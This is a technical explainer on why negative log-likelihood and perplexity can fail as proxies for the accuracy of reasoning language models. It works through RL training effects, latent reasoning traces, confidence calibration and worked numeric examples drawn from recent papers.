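# Negative log-likelihood as a proxy metric for reasoning models

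## What likelihood and task accuracy each measure

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words or fragments in a passage gives the probability that the model would produce that passage. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, so a low NLL means that the model predicts the passage well. NLL on held-out text (text outside the training data) is the standard metric for language models. Researchers usually evaluate reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, by the share of problems they solve. Measuring that share takes much more computation, so researchers often use NLL as a proxy, although a model with a lower NLL does not always solve more problems.

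In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 39,000 short-answer mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. The direct-answer copy learned to state the recorded answer without any reasoning. The reward-trained copy wrote out its reasoning first and was rewarded only when its final answer was correct. On held-out problems, the direct-answer copy gave the correct answers a much higher likelihood, with a perplexity (a rescaled NLL, where lower is better) of 2.74, against 16.9 for the reward-trained copy. But it solved only 9.9% of the problems, while the reward-trained copy solved 28.6%.

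Noise does not explain the gap. The 16.9 averages two training runs that differed a good deal, and it uses one sample of reasoning per problem, which understates the reward-trained copy's likelihood. But with 32 samples per problem, the direct-answer copy still gave the correct answer a higher average log-probability, −1.01 compared with −2.01 for the reward-trained copy. Before any of this training, the model had a perplexity of 137 and solved about 10% of the problems. Reward training improved both measures, so likelihood was not irrelevant, but direct-answer training greatly improved perplexity without improving accuracy. Anyone choosing between the two copies by perplexity would have picked the less accurate one. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, point out that perplexity mixes confidence with correctness, so a less accurate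 model can get the better score.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

In this hypothetical example, a problem's recorded answer is 3/4, which the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits into three tokens. The probabilities are invented.

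| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.916 |
| / | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Whole answer | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 | 1.245 |

The average NLL per token is 1.245 / 3 = 0.415. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here e^0.415 = 1.51. It is effectively the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model assigned probability 1 to every correct token.

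Cross-entropy loss is another name for the same quantity. Cross-entropy compares two probability distributions by summing −y log ŷ over every possible token, where y is the true probability and ŷ is the model's. In a real text the next token is known, so y is 1 for that token and 0 for all others, and the sum reduces to the negative log of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is the average of this value over a dataset. If the three tokens above were the whole dataset, the loss would be 0.415.

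Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, as the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* notes when defining it. A different tokenizer might treat 3/4 as a single token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.288, the NLL of the answer would still be 1.245, but the perplexity would be 3.47 instead of 1.51. Some researchers therefore divide the total NLL by the number of bytes in the text. In base-2 logarithms, that gives 0.60 bits per byte under both tokenizers.

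### Scoring a fixed text and generating a new one

In the 3/4 calculation, a researcher gives the model the problem together with the finished answer and reads off the probability it assigns to the actual next token at each position, so the model doesn't have to write anything. It predicts each token from the correct preceding text, even if it favoured a different token earlier. This is called teacher forcing. Training on text works the same way, and because the whole text is available in advance, the network can process every position in a single pass.

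When a model generates text, each token it produces joins the input for the next one, and nothing replaces a wrong token with the correct one. Suppose that in the example the most probable first token is "1", with a probability of 0.5, rather than "3". Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, will then start with "1" every time and never produce 3/4. Teacher forcing adds 0.916 to the negative log-likelihood for that position and continues from "3". Random sampling, which draws each token according to its probability, produces 3/4 in 28.8% of attempts.

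Temperature is a number by which the software divides the model's scores before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, which gives plain sampling. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely words, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. In a four-word example from *Large Language Models*, the most likely word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. Researchers normally compute NLL at temperature 1.

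The difference between scoring a solution and generating one grows with length. A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to every token of a 300-token solution has a near-perfect perplexity of 1.01 on it, but its chance of writing exactly that solution is below 5%. It may well write a different correct solution. It may also make a mistake at token 40 and never recover, which the perplexity of the fixed solution does not reflect.

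### How developers train and score a reasoning model

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage in the making of an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, which comes first and takes most of the computing power, lowers cross-entropy loss on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from academic papers and code. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also lowers NLL, but on example responses. The reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples in which other models had written long reasoning traces before the answers. The model is then tuned on pairs of better and worse responses, and finally learns from its own attempts through reinforcement learning (RL). On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest with 30 problems, the larger Olmo model scored 66.2% after SFT, 70.7% after tuning on the paired responses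 and 78.1% after the longest RL run.

The RL stage maximises expected reward rather than likelihood. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) describes the usual form. The model receives a problem x and writes a response y, which includes both the trace and the answer. A checking program returns a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise, and training maximises J(θ) = E[r] over problems and sampled responses. Each update makes responses that earned a 1 more probable and those that earned a 0 less probable. The objective includes no human-written solutions or ordinary text, so any change that binary-reward RL makes to the likelihood of such text is a side effect.

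Accuracy can also be measured in several ways. Greedy accuracy is the share of problems a model solves when it always takes its most probable token. Sampled accuracy is the share it solves when it samples tokens at temperature 1. If the model in the 3/4 example answers without reasoning, and the checker rejects equivalents such as 0.75, its greedy accuracy on that problem is 0 and its sampled accuracy is 28.8%. Many published accuracies use settings between these two. Ettinger and colleagues and Yue and colleagues both sample at temperature 0.6 and discard the least probable tokens at each step, so their accuracies are for a sharper distribution than the one NLL is normally computed on.

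Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives it as 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for p = 0.288 and eight attempts comes to 93%. The score for a dataset is the average over its problems, and it can distinguish models that have the same single-attempt accuracy. On a test of two problems, a model that always solves one and never the other has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 50%. A model that solves each problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@8 is 99.6%. In practice, researchers sample n responses, where n is larger than k, count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n are all wrong. *N-GRPO* (2026) uses this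 estimator with n = 32.

A large k also gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer, so *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32. Yue and colleagues, who use much larger values, checked for lucky guesses on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that their base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one response contained correct reasoning, so guessing is an unlikely explanation for most of the solved problems, at least on that dataset.

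### Four quantities that share a name

Researchers use "likelihood" and "perplexity" for at least four measurements on reasoning models, all of which use the same formula on different text.

| Quantity | Text whose tokens count | What precedes it | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text NLL | Ordinary documents | Nothing but the document itself | How well does the model predict text in general? |
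| Answer NLL | The reference answer, which the dataset records as correct | The problem, and the model's own trace if it writes one | How much probability does the model give to the right answer? |
| Expert-trace NLL | A solution by a human expert or a stronger model | The problem | How well does the model predict each step of a good solution? |
| NLL of the model's own output | A response that the model itself sampled | The problem | How concentrated are the model's responses? |

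Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure plain-text NLL on 10 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The model writes no reasoning before or during this measurement, so the result gives no direct evidence of what it could do after a thousand tokens of reasoning.

Answer NLL is the closest of the four to accuracy. When a model answers without a trace, the exponential of minus its total answer NLL equals the probability that it samples the reference answer. The opening case compared answer NLLs under unequal conditions, because the direct-answer copy went straight from problem to answer, while the reward-trained copy wrote its own trace first. Answer NLL is harder to estimate with a trace, because the answer's probability depends on which trace the model writes.

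To assess a model's grasp of the steps as well as the result, Patel and colleagues run solutions from three strong open models through it and collect statistics on the last 1,000 tokens of each. They reason that a model too weak to solve a problem may still give high probability to the crucial steps when it is given the steps before them. But the probabilities also depend on wording, so a model that would solve the problem by another method, or only phrase it differently, is penalized at every token where it departs from the strong model's solution.

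The NLL of a model's own output is computed without a reference answer, so it does not measure correctness. A model that always gave the same wrong answer with complete certainty would have an NLL of zero. Yue and colleagues apply the same perplexity formula to a base model's own responses, responses from a version of that model after RL, and responses from OpenAI's o1, all on two contest problems. These comparisons are sensible, but a reported drop in perplexity means little unless the reader knows which model or person wrote the text.

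### Why researchers want a proxy

Measuring a reasoning model's accuracy takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate a full response to each problem. Ettinger and colleagues average AIME scores over 32 responses per problem and allow up to 32,768 tokens for each response, so one score on a 30-problem test requires 960 long responses. Evaluation took between 10 and 20% of the computing budget while they were developing the recipe for their smaller model. Some tests also need human graders or laboratory work. By contrast, computing NLL on a fixed text takes one pass through the network.

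Task accuracy counts each attempt as a success or a failure, so a model that nearly solved a problem scores the same as one that wrote nonsense. Accuracy also varies between runs of the same model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Ettinger and colleagues found an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, which can hide a small real improvement.

Small models may score too low on a task for accuracy to rank them. On a set of LeetCode programming problems, five fully open base models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.0 and 1.4%, and developers would like to choose their training data using far smaller models. Ettinger and colleagues therefore judge small experimental models by the NLL per byte of the correct answers. There is good evidence for this substitution. *Signal and Noise* (2025) tested whether this measure or each benchmark's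 usual score better predicted, from models with 150 million parameters, how models with a billion would compare. NLL per byte led to better decisions on 90% of the benchmarks and helped most on tasks that small models could not do at all. But the comparison scored answers without a preceding reasoning trace, so it supports using answer NLL to guide pretraining but does not show how the measure behaves once a model has learned to reason.

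Some tasks have no accuracy score. A program can compare a short numerical answer with the recorded one, but it cannot easily grade a proof written in ordinary prose. Kwiatkowski and colleagues work with about 50,000 such proofs, each with a reference text but no checker. A researcher can still compute the likelihood of the reference proof, but a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the reference is only one of them. Without a checker, the researcher also has no accuracy score for testing whether better likelihood goes with better proofs.

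## How reasoning training can raise likelihood as a side effect

When Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained a Llama model with binary-reward RL, its answer perplexity fell from 137 to 16.9, although the reward did not measure likelihood. The same training raised a Qwen model's perplexity from 13 to 35. Both outcomes are mathematically possible for models that use reasoning traces.

### The trace as a hidden variable

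A dataset of problems and answers does not record the reasoning that connects them. Statisticians call an unrecorded quantity of this kind a hidden, or latent, variable. Let x be the problem, z the trace, a* the reference answer and π the model's probability. The model's chance of giving the reference answer is an average over all the traces it might write:

π(a*|x) = E_z[π(a*|x, z)]

The vertical bar means "given", and E_z is the average over traces, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. This average is the marginal likelihood, and its negative natural logarithm is the marginal NLL of the whole answer. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) presents an early training method that optimizes this quantity.

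The model writes the trace z after reading only x, so z brings in no outside evidence about the answer. By the data processing inequality, processing a message cannot add information to it, so a predictor with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from reading the trace. A language model, however, does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing a trace gives it more computation to use in predicting the answer. If it must answer 47 × 83 at once, it has a single pass through the network to find the first digit of 3901. If it first writes 47 × 80 = 3760 and 47 × 3 = 141, only an addition remains, which makes the answer easier to predict.

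*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what a computationally limited observer can extract. Computation can increase this kind of information, which violates the data processing inequality. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with measures that limit the observer's computing time.

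*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives a theory of when the extra steps reduce error. It treats answering as a choice among N possible answers and derives an error that grows as N^(2/d), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the inputs. A reasoning trace replaces the one large choice with several small ones, whose numbers of options multiply to N but whose errors at most add up. With d = 4, a single choice among 10,000 answers has a relative error of 100, while four successive choices among 10 options have a total of 12.6. With only four possible answers, the direct choice has a relative error of 2 and two successive choices between 2 options have a total of 2.8, so reasoning increases the error.

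The derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, such as an equal number of training examples for every answer. To check it against a real model, Nadgir and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on 4,407 school-level word problems. The model's next-token predictions were far more concentrated along human-written solutions than they were when it was prompted for only the answer. This fits the theory, but a concentrated prediction can still be wrong, and the model did not write those solutions.

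### Why scoring one trace overstates the NLL

No one can sum over every possible trace, so researchers often sample one trace, compute the NLL of the reference answer after it, and average the results over many problems. This gives too high a value. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality:

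log E_z[π(a*|x, z)] ≥ E_z[log π(a*|x, z)]

Suppose a model writes one of two traces with equal probability. It gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.001 after the other. The single-trace NLLs are 0.105 and 6.908, which average 3.51. But the model's overall probability of giving the answer is 0.4505, so the marginal NLL is 0.80.

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the right-hand side of the inequality as a training objective and expresses the gap as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first distribution is over the traces the model writes given the problem, and the second is over the traces it would write if it also had to end at the reference answer. In the example, the gap is 2.71 because the model writes the bad trace half the time, but that trace accounts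 for only about 0.1% of its correct answers. The gap would be zero if every trace gave the answer the same probability.

Sampling several traces narrows the gap, provided that the researcher averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm:

L_n = E[log((1/n) Σ π(a*|x, z_i))]

Here z_1 to z_n are n independently sampled traces. In the example, −L_n is 3.51 with one trace, 2.15 with two, 1.21 with four and 0.81 with 32, close to the true 0.80. Adding traces never loosens the bound. The average of n + 1 probabilities equals the average of the n + 1 averages that each leave out one probability, so Jensen's inequality gives L_(n+1) ≥ L_n.

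The gap matters when researchers compare a model before and after training. If training made both traces give the answer a probability of 0.45, the single-trace NLL would fall from 3.51 to 0.80, but the model would solve the problem no more often than before. The single-trace NLL can therefore fall just because the traces give the answer more similar probabilities.

### What a correct answer contributes to the update

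Binary-reward RL adjusts the model along the gradient of expected reward, the direction in which small parameter changes raise it fastest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, write this gradient, for a sampled trace z and answer a with reward r, as

∇J = E[r · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(a|x, z))]

If the sampled answer is wrong, r is 0 and the sample adds nothing to the gradient. (Most software also subtracts an average reward, which lowers the probability of wrong responses, but this reduces noise without changing the expected update.) If the answer is right and matches the reference, r is 1 and a = a*. The part of the gradient that concerns the answer is then ∇log π(a*|x, z), the same gradient supervised fine-tuning would compute for the reference answer after that trace. RL therefore does some likelihood training, even though the reward doesn't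 include likelihood.

It does so mostly on traces that already succeed. Averaged over the answers the model might sample, the gradient becomes

∇J = E_z[π(a*|x, z) · (∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(a*|x, z))]

In the example, the answer part has a weight of 0.9 after the good trace and 0.001 after the bad one. The single-trace objective of Tang and colleagues instead gives it a weight of 1 after every trace. Zhou and colleagues object to this and hypothesize that it could promote poor reasoning. For example, if a trace ends with a total of 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, the objective still trains the model to write 6.

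The trace part of the gradient can lower the marginal NLL on its own. If the model learns to write the good trace 90% of the time, the answer's probability rises to 0.81 and the marginal NLL falls from 0.80 to 0.21, even though the probabilities after each trace are unchanged. There is some evidence that RL works mainly this way. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports experiments in which the success rate of each reasoning pattern often stayed stable during training, and its theory then assumes that only the choice of pattern changes. But a stable success rate does not imply a stable NLL. If the answer's probability after some traces fell from 0.001 to 0.00001, the success rate would hardly change, but the NLL after those traces would rise by 4.6.

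The derivation also assumes that only one string counts as correct. If the checker accepts 0.75 as well as 3/4, RL raises their combined probability, and the model may come to mostly produce the one that isn't the dataset's reference answer. In that case accuracy improves while the NLL of the reference answer rises.

### Why rarely solved problems get little signal

Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem, which under the one-string assumption equals the marginal likelihood. Basic calculus relates the gradients of p and its logarithm:

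∇log p = (1/p) ∇p

RL follows ∇p, where p is the marginal likelihood of the reference answer, and maximum-likelihood training follows ∇log p. On a single problem the two gradients point in the same direction, so a small expected RL step raises p. This is the strongest reason to expect a side effect on likelihood, and it doesn't depend on experimental results.

When there are many problems, the factor 1/p matters. In the simplest model, each problem has one adjustable score, which the logistic function converts into a probability p. The gradient with respect to that score is p(1 − p) for RL, which maximizes p, and 1 − p for maximum likelihood, which maximizes log p. RL's gradient is therefore 250 times larger for a problem with p = 0.5 than for one with p = 0.001, whereas maximum likelihood's gradient is about twice as large for the problem with p = 0.001.

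Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference as a series:

−log p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the NLL can be written as the series −ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + ..., where each power (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Standard RL minimises only the first term, the failure rate 1 − p. This is close to the NLL on a problem with p = 0.9 (0.1 compared with 0.105), but far below it on one with p = 0.0001 (0.9999 compared with 9.21). MaxRL keeps more terms of the series as the number of sampled attempts grows.

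GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, divides each reward's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, which changes the weights again. Tajwar and colleagues' formulas give the following multipliers on ∇p.

| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RL | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10.1 | 2 | 10.1 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | 14.9 | 2 | 1.01 |
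| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |

Theorists disagree about how much the weights matter. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that each of these algorithms maximizes an increasing function of p. The function is p for plain RL, close to log p for methods that train only on correct samples, and close to the arcsine of √p for GRPO. A flexible enough model fully trained on any of these functions would give correct answers a probability of 1. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another function to p, though they accept that the choice may affect the course of training.

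Tajwar and colleagues tested this on image classification, where they could also compute the exact likelihood. A standard network trained on ImageNet with binary rewards started with a low success rate and made no meaningful progress, even with very many samples per image. The same network improved steadily when trained with maximum likelihood. The test isolates the effect of the weighting well, but it didn't involve a language model or reasoning traces.

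Reweighting cannot help when no attempt succeeds. At p = 0.001, all 16 attempts at a problem fail 98% of the time, and the usual algorithms then make no update for that problem. Davis and Recht conclude more generally that the base model must already succeed sometimes. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives that problems with success rates near 0 or 1 teach the model little, and recommends training on those in between. This uses computing power sensibly if the goal is accuracy. But the hardest problems contribute most to the average NLL, and with this training the model can improve on them only through what it learns from other problems.

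### The same training can lower or raise the average NLL

Consider four problems, each of which a model solves with probability 0.2. The mean NLL is 1.61. The two outcomes below are invented.

| | Probabilities of the reference answers | Mean success | Mean NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 20% | 1.61 |
| Outcome A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.05 | 69% | 0.83 |
| Outcome B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0001 | 68% | 2.38 |

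In both outcomes the model gets much better at three problems and worse at the fourth. Mean success is almost the same, but the NLL halves in A and rises by almost half in B. The NLL breaks even when the probability on the fourth problem is about 0.002. Binary-reward RL does very little to keep the probability above that level, because a drop from 0.05 to 0.0001 lowers mean success by only about one percentage point.

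Sampled accuracy would not reliably show which outcome had occurred. On a single problem, a model with a success probability of 0.05 fails all 16 attempts 44% of the time, so it can easily look the same as a model with a success probability of 0.0001.

This happened in practice too. In the training runs of Tajwar and colleagues, GRPO and RLOO (a standard method that compares each attempt with the average of the others) drove the success rates of individual problems towards 0 and 1, while MaxRL kept them spread over the range. Whether the average NLL improves depends on how close to 0 the rates get, which the theory does not predict. The theory also covers only the problems in the training set. NLL on held-out problems can fall only if what the model learned carries over to them, and that has to be measured.

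### Answer format as a rival explanation

A model can also raise the likelihood of reference answers by learning the dataset's answer format. Suppose a model works out the right answer half the time, but writes it in that format in only 30% of those cases. The reference string has a probability of 0.15 and an NLL of 1.90. If training teaches the model to use the format every time, the probability rises to 0.5 and the NLL falls to 0.69, even though the model still works out the right answer only half the time.

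There is good evidence that RL teaches format. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that rewarded any answer the checker could parse, right or wrong. Performance on the MATH500 problems still improved by about 29%, though rewarding correct answers did better. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared four released RL-trained models of about seven billion parameters with their base models. Lyu scored their outputs on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics with programs copied from public code, and pooled the comparisons that showed a clear gain. The average gain was 22.5 percentage points with these programs, but only 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a program that recognised an answer wherever the model stated it. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from format,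 because the RL models had learned to put their answers in the box that the public programs read. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowers the share to 75%.

Lyu's result does not hold in every case. For one pair of models with 32 billion parameters, almost none of the gain came from format. On free-form mathematics, the kind of problem the models had trained on, both the base and RL models boxed nearly all their answers. Lyu measured accuracy, but likelihood is probably more sensitive to format because it depends on every token of the reference string, including details that a checker ignores.

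The most direct evidence about likelihood itself comes from the direct-answer copy of Llama, whose perplexity improved greatly with no gain in accuracy. The copy had presumably learned the format and which answers are common, both of which lower the NLL without making the model better at solving problems. The smaller improvement after RL is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning on its own. But format is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because copies that wrote traces and trained on a log-probability reward reached a perplexity of 2.30, slightly better than the 2.74 of the direct-answer copy, which had learned the same format.

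Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, use held-out answer NLL as their main measure of supervised training data and take two precautions against this problem. They score multiple-choice questions on the full text of each option instead of its letter, and they track the NLL of long responses, which should rise if the model is only learning to give short answers. In their largest comparison, the NLL of long responses fell slightly. This check is easy to run and worth copying, but it would not detect a model that had learned a separate format for each task.

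Even when the model gets better at the task, the trace may not be the reason. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut traces off after each token and measured how much the model's probability for its final answer differed from its probability after the full trace. By this measure, binary-reward RL made the answer less dependent on the trace on 19 of 40 tasks. Where the finished model's traces mattered little and did not lead an outside model to the answer, training without any reasoning gave similar or better accuracy. The hidden-variable account explains little on such tasks, since the answer is about as probable after one trace as after another. The account is best supported on tasks where RL improved accuracy by more than 50 points, because dependence on the trace rose reliably there.

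### Ordinary text

None of these mechanisms implies a better plain-text NLL. The RL objective doesn't include ordinary documents, and without a reasoning trace the model can't use the extra computation that makes answers easier to predict. RL changes the same parameters that the model uses to predict plain text, so it may shift the plain-text NLL, but the theory doesn't determine whether the NLL rises or falls. Tang and colleagues and Kwiatkowski and colleagues add a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which should limit the shift. But the penalty applies to responses the model writes, so its predictions for other text can still change.

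*RLP* (2025) reports a lower NLL on Wikipedia text after training with reasoning, but the reward in that training was the improvement in predicting ordinary text. It is still a conjecture that rewarding correct answers also makes a model better at predicting text in general.

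## How likelihood and accuracy can move in opposite directions

Because the NLL depends on confidence as well as correctness, a model can become more accurate and still get a worse NLL if it also becomes overconfident in its wrong answers. In longer texts, the NLL also averages over many tokens that don't affect whether the solution is correct.

### Confidence in a two-choice test

Veličković and colleagues analyse questions with two possible answers. A model picks the right one on a share a of the questions and always gives its pick the same probability c, its confidence. The right answer then has probability c when the model is right and 1 − c when it is wrong, so the average answer NLL is

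NLL = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

A model with 70% accuracy and a confidence of 0.7 has an NLL of 0.61. A model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99 has an NLL of 0.93, so anyone choosing by likelihood would pick the less accurate model. Nearly all of the 0.93 comes from the wrong answers, each of which has an NLL of 4.61.

Setting the NLLs of two models equal gives the accuracy at which they tie. If the old model's NLL is L and the new model's confidence is c′, the new model needs an accuracy of

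a′ = (L + log(1 − c′)) / (log(1 − c′) − log c′)

Plotting a′ against confidence gives an iso-perplexity curve, on which all models have the same perplexity. Models above the curve have better perplexity than the old model, and those below it have worse perplexity. The formula gives these values for two hypothetical old models.

| Confidence of the new model | Accuracy needed to match 70% at confidence 0.7 | Accuracy needed to match 90% at confidence 0.6 |
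|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72.0% | 76.3% |
| 0.9 | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| 0.99 | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| 0.999 | 91.2% | 92.0% |

If the 70% model's accuracy rose to 76% and its confidence to 0.9, its perplexity would get worse. Similarly, Veličković and colleagues find that when the old model guesses at random, many increases in confidence require accuracy to rise by more than 5 to 10 percentage points before perplexity improves. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because a single wrong answer given with certainty has an infinite NLL.

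Too little confidence can give a more accurate model a worse NLL. A model that is right 90% of the time but gives its answers a probability of only 0.6 has an NLL of 0.55. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 0.8 has a better NLL of 0.50, even though it makes twice as many errors.

Real models are more confident in some answers than in others. If a model's wrong answers are mostly ones it gave with low confidence, its loss is much lower than the formula implies. The curves show that choosing a model by likelihood can mean choosing the less accurate one, but not how often this happens.

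Veličković and colleagues looked for such cases in practice by training a small Transformer (the network design behind most language models) to compute parity, or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The training strings had up to 16 bits. They saved and tested a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so checkpoints with better perplexity were usually more accurate. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was one of the most confident.

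The cause was distribution shift, a difference between the training and test data. On strings of familiar length, the model became more confident as it became more accurate. On longer strings, the confident checkpoints sometimes kept their accuracy, but their mistakes raised the negative log-likelihood far more. These checkpoints come from one small model on a task that Transformers are known to extend poorly to longer inputs, so they illustrate the failure but can't be used to estimate how common it is. The result is most relevant when researchers test a reasoning model on longer or harder problems than it trained on.

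### How averaging can hide a fatal error

Veličković and colleagues also prove a theorem about copying. The model reads a string of 0s and 1s followed by a stop symbol, and then has to write the string out again. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it. Its position encodings, the numbers that represent where each token stands, stay within fixed bounds. The widely used rotary encodings meet this condition.
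- It decodes greedily, and the software keeps every probability above some tiny positive floor.
- There is an endless string whose opening stretches the model always copies correctly, however long they are, giving each bit a probability of at least 1 − γ.

It follows that for every sufficiently large length, the model copies some other string wrongly, even though the average NLL of the correct copy is barely above −log(1 − γ). If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the average NLL of the correct copies of these other strings approaches zero as the strings get longer.

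The proof relies on a result by Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. If two prompts have the same length and last token, and differ in a small enough fraction of their tokens, such a Transformer gives almost the same next-token probabilities for both. Changing one bit of a very long string changes only a tiny fraction of it, so the model still writes out the original string, which is wrong in exactly one place.

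Suppose the string has 1,000 bits, and the model gives a probability of 0.9999 to each of the 999 unchanged bits and 0.0001 to the changed one. The total NLL is 9.31, of which the changed bit contributes 9.21, so the error is clear from the total. It is hard to see after dividing by the length, because the average is only 0.0093 per bit, a near-perfect perplexity of 1.01, even though the chance of sampling a correct copy is about 1 in 11,000.

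Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small Transformer trained to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, the models' predictions for the two became more alike, the probability of copying the final 1 collapsed, and the two perplexities converged. The Gemma results were noisy because the model has a far larger vocabulary than the theorem's three symbols and is bad at counting, so it sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. The overall trend fits the theorem, but a long run of identical digits is an unusually hard test for a model that counts poorly.

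The theorem is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. It guarantees that failing strings exist, but not that they are common or short enough to matter. It also concerns one model on two inputs, whereas a researcher choosing a model compares two models on the same inputs. Pasten and colleagues note that their proof covers a fixed number of reasoning steps and does not hold if the number grows with the input, so the theorem may not apply to long reasoning traces.

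In a more practical test, Pasten and colleagues took 100 Python functions, made a second version of each with a one-token syntax error, and asked models whether the code would compile. The right answer differs between the two versions, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct changed its answer for only 21% of the pairs, and phi-4 never did. So a single decisive token can have too little effect on a model at realistic input lengths. But the models had to answer immediately, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning first would have helped.

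### Most tokens do not decide the solution

A written solution contains many tokens that any competent model can predict, such as "we", "therefore" and repeated variable names. Only a few tokens determine whether the solution works. In this invented example, two models score the same 1,000-token solution, which has ten decisive tokens.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average NLL of the 990 routine tokens | 0.10 | 0.08 |
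| Probability of each decisive token | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average NLL of all tokens | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Chance of getting all ten decisive tokens right | 35% | 0.1% |

Model B has the lower NLL because it predicts the routine wording slightly better, but it would almost never get all the decisive steps right. Unlike in the copying example, using the total NLL doesn't correct the ranking, because Model B's total is also lower (86 against 100).

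Easy tokens can dominate the average in real text too. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) reports that putting a long run of nonsense words in front of a short, meaningful sentence lowered the perplexity from 17.21 to 5.85.

The best evidence on dilution comes from research on long documents. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that Llama 2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. A model can predict most tokens well from the sentences just before them, without using the rest of the document.

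In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) separated the tokens that matter to the answer from the rest. In one test, a model has to find a number in a long list and report it in a full sentence. Most of the sentence can be predicted from the question, and only the number requires the list. For two models, on prompts of 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, the perplexity of the number tracked accuracy closely, while the perplexity of the other words had almost no relation to it.

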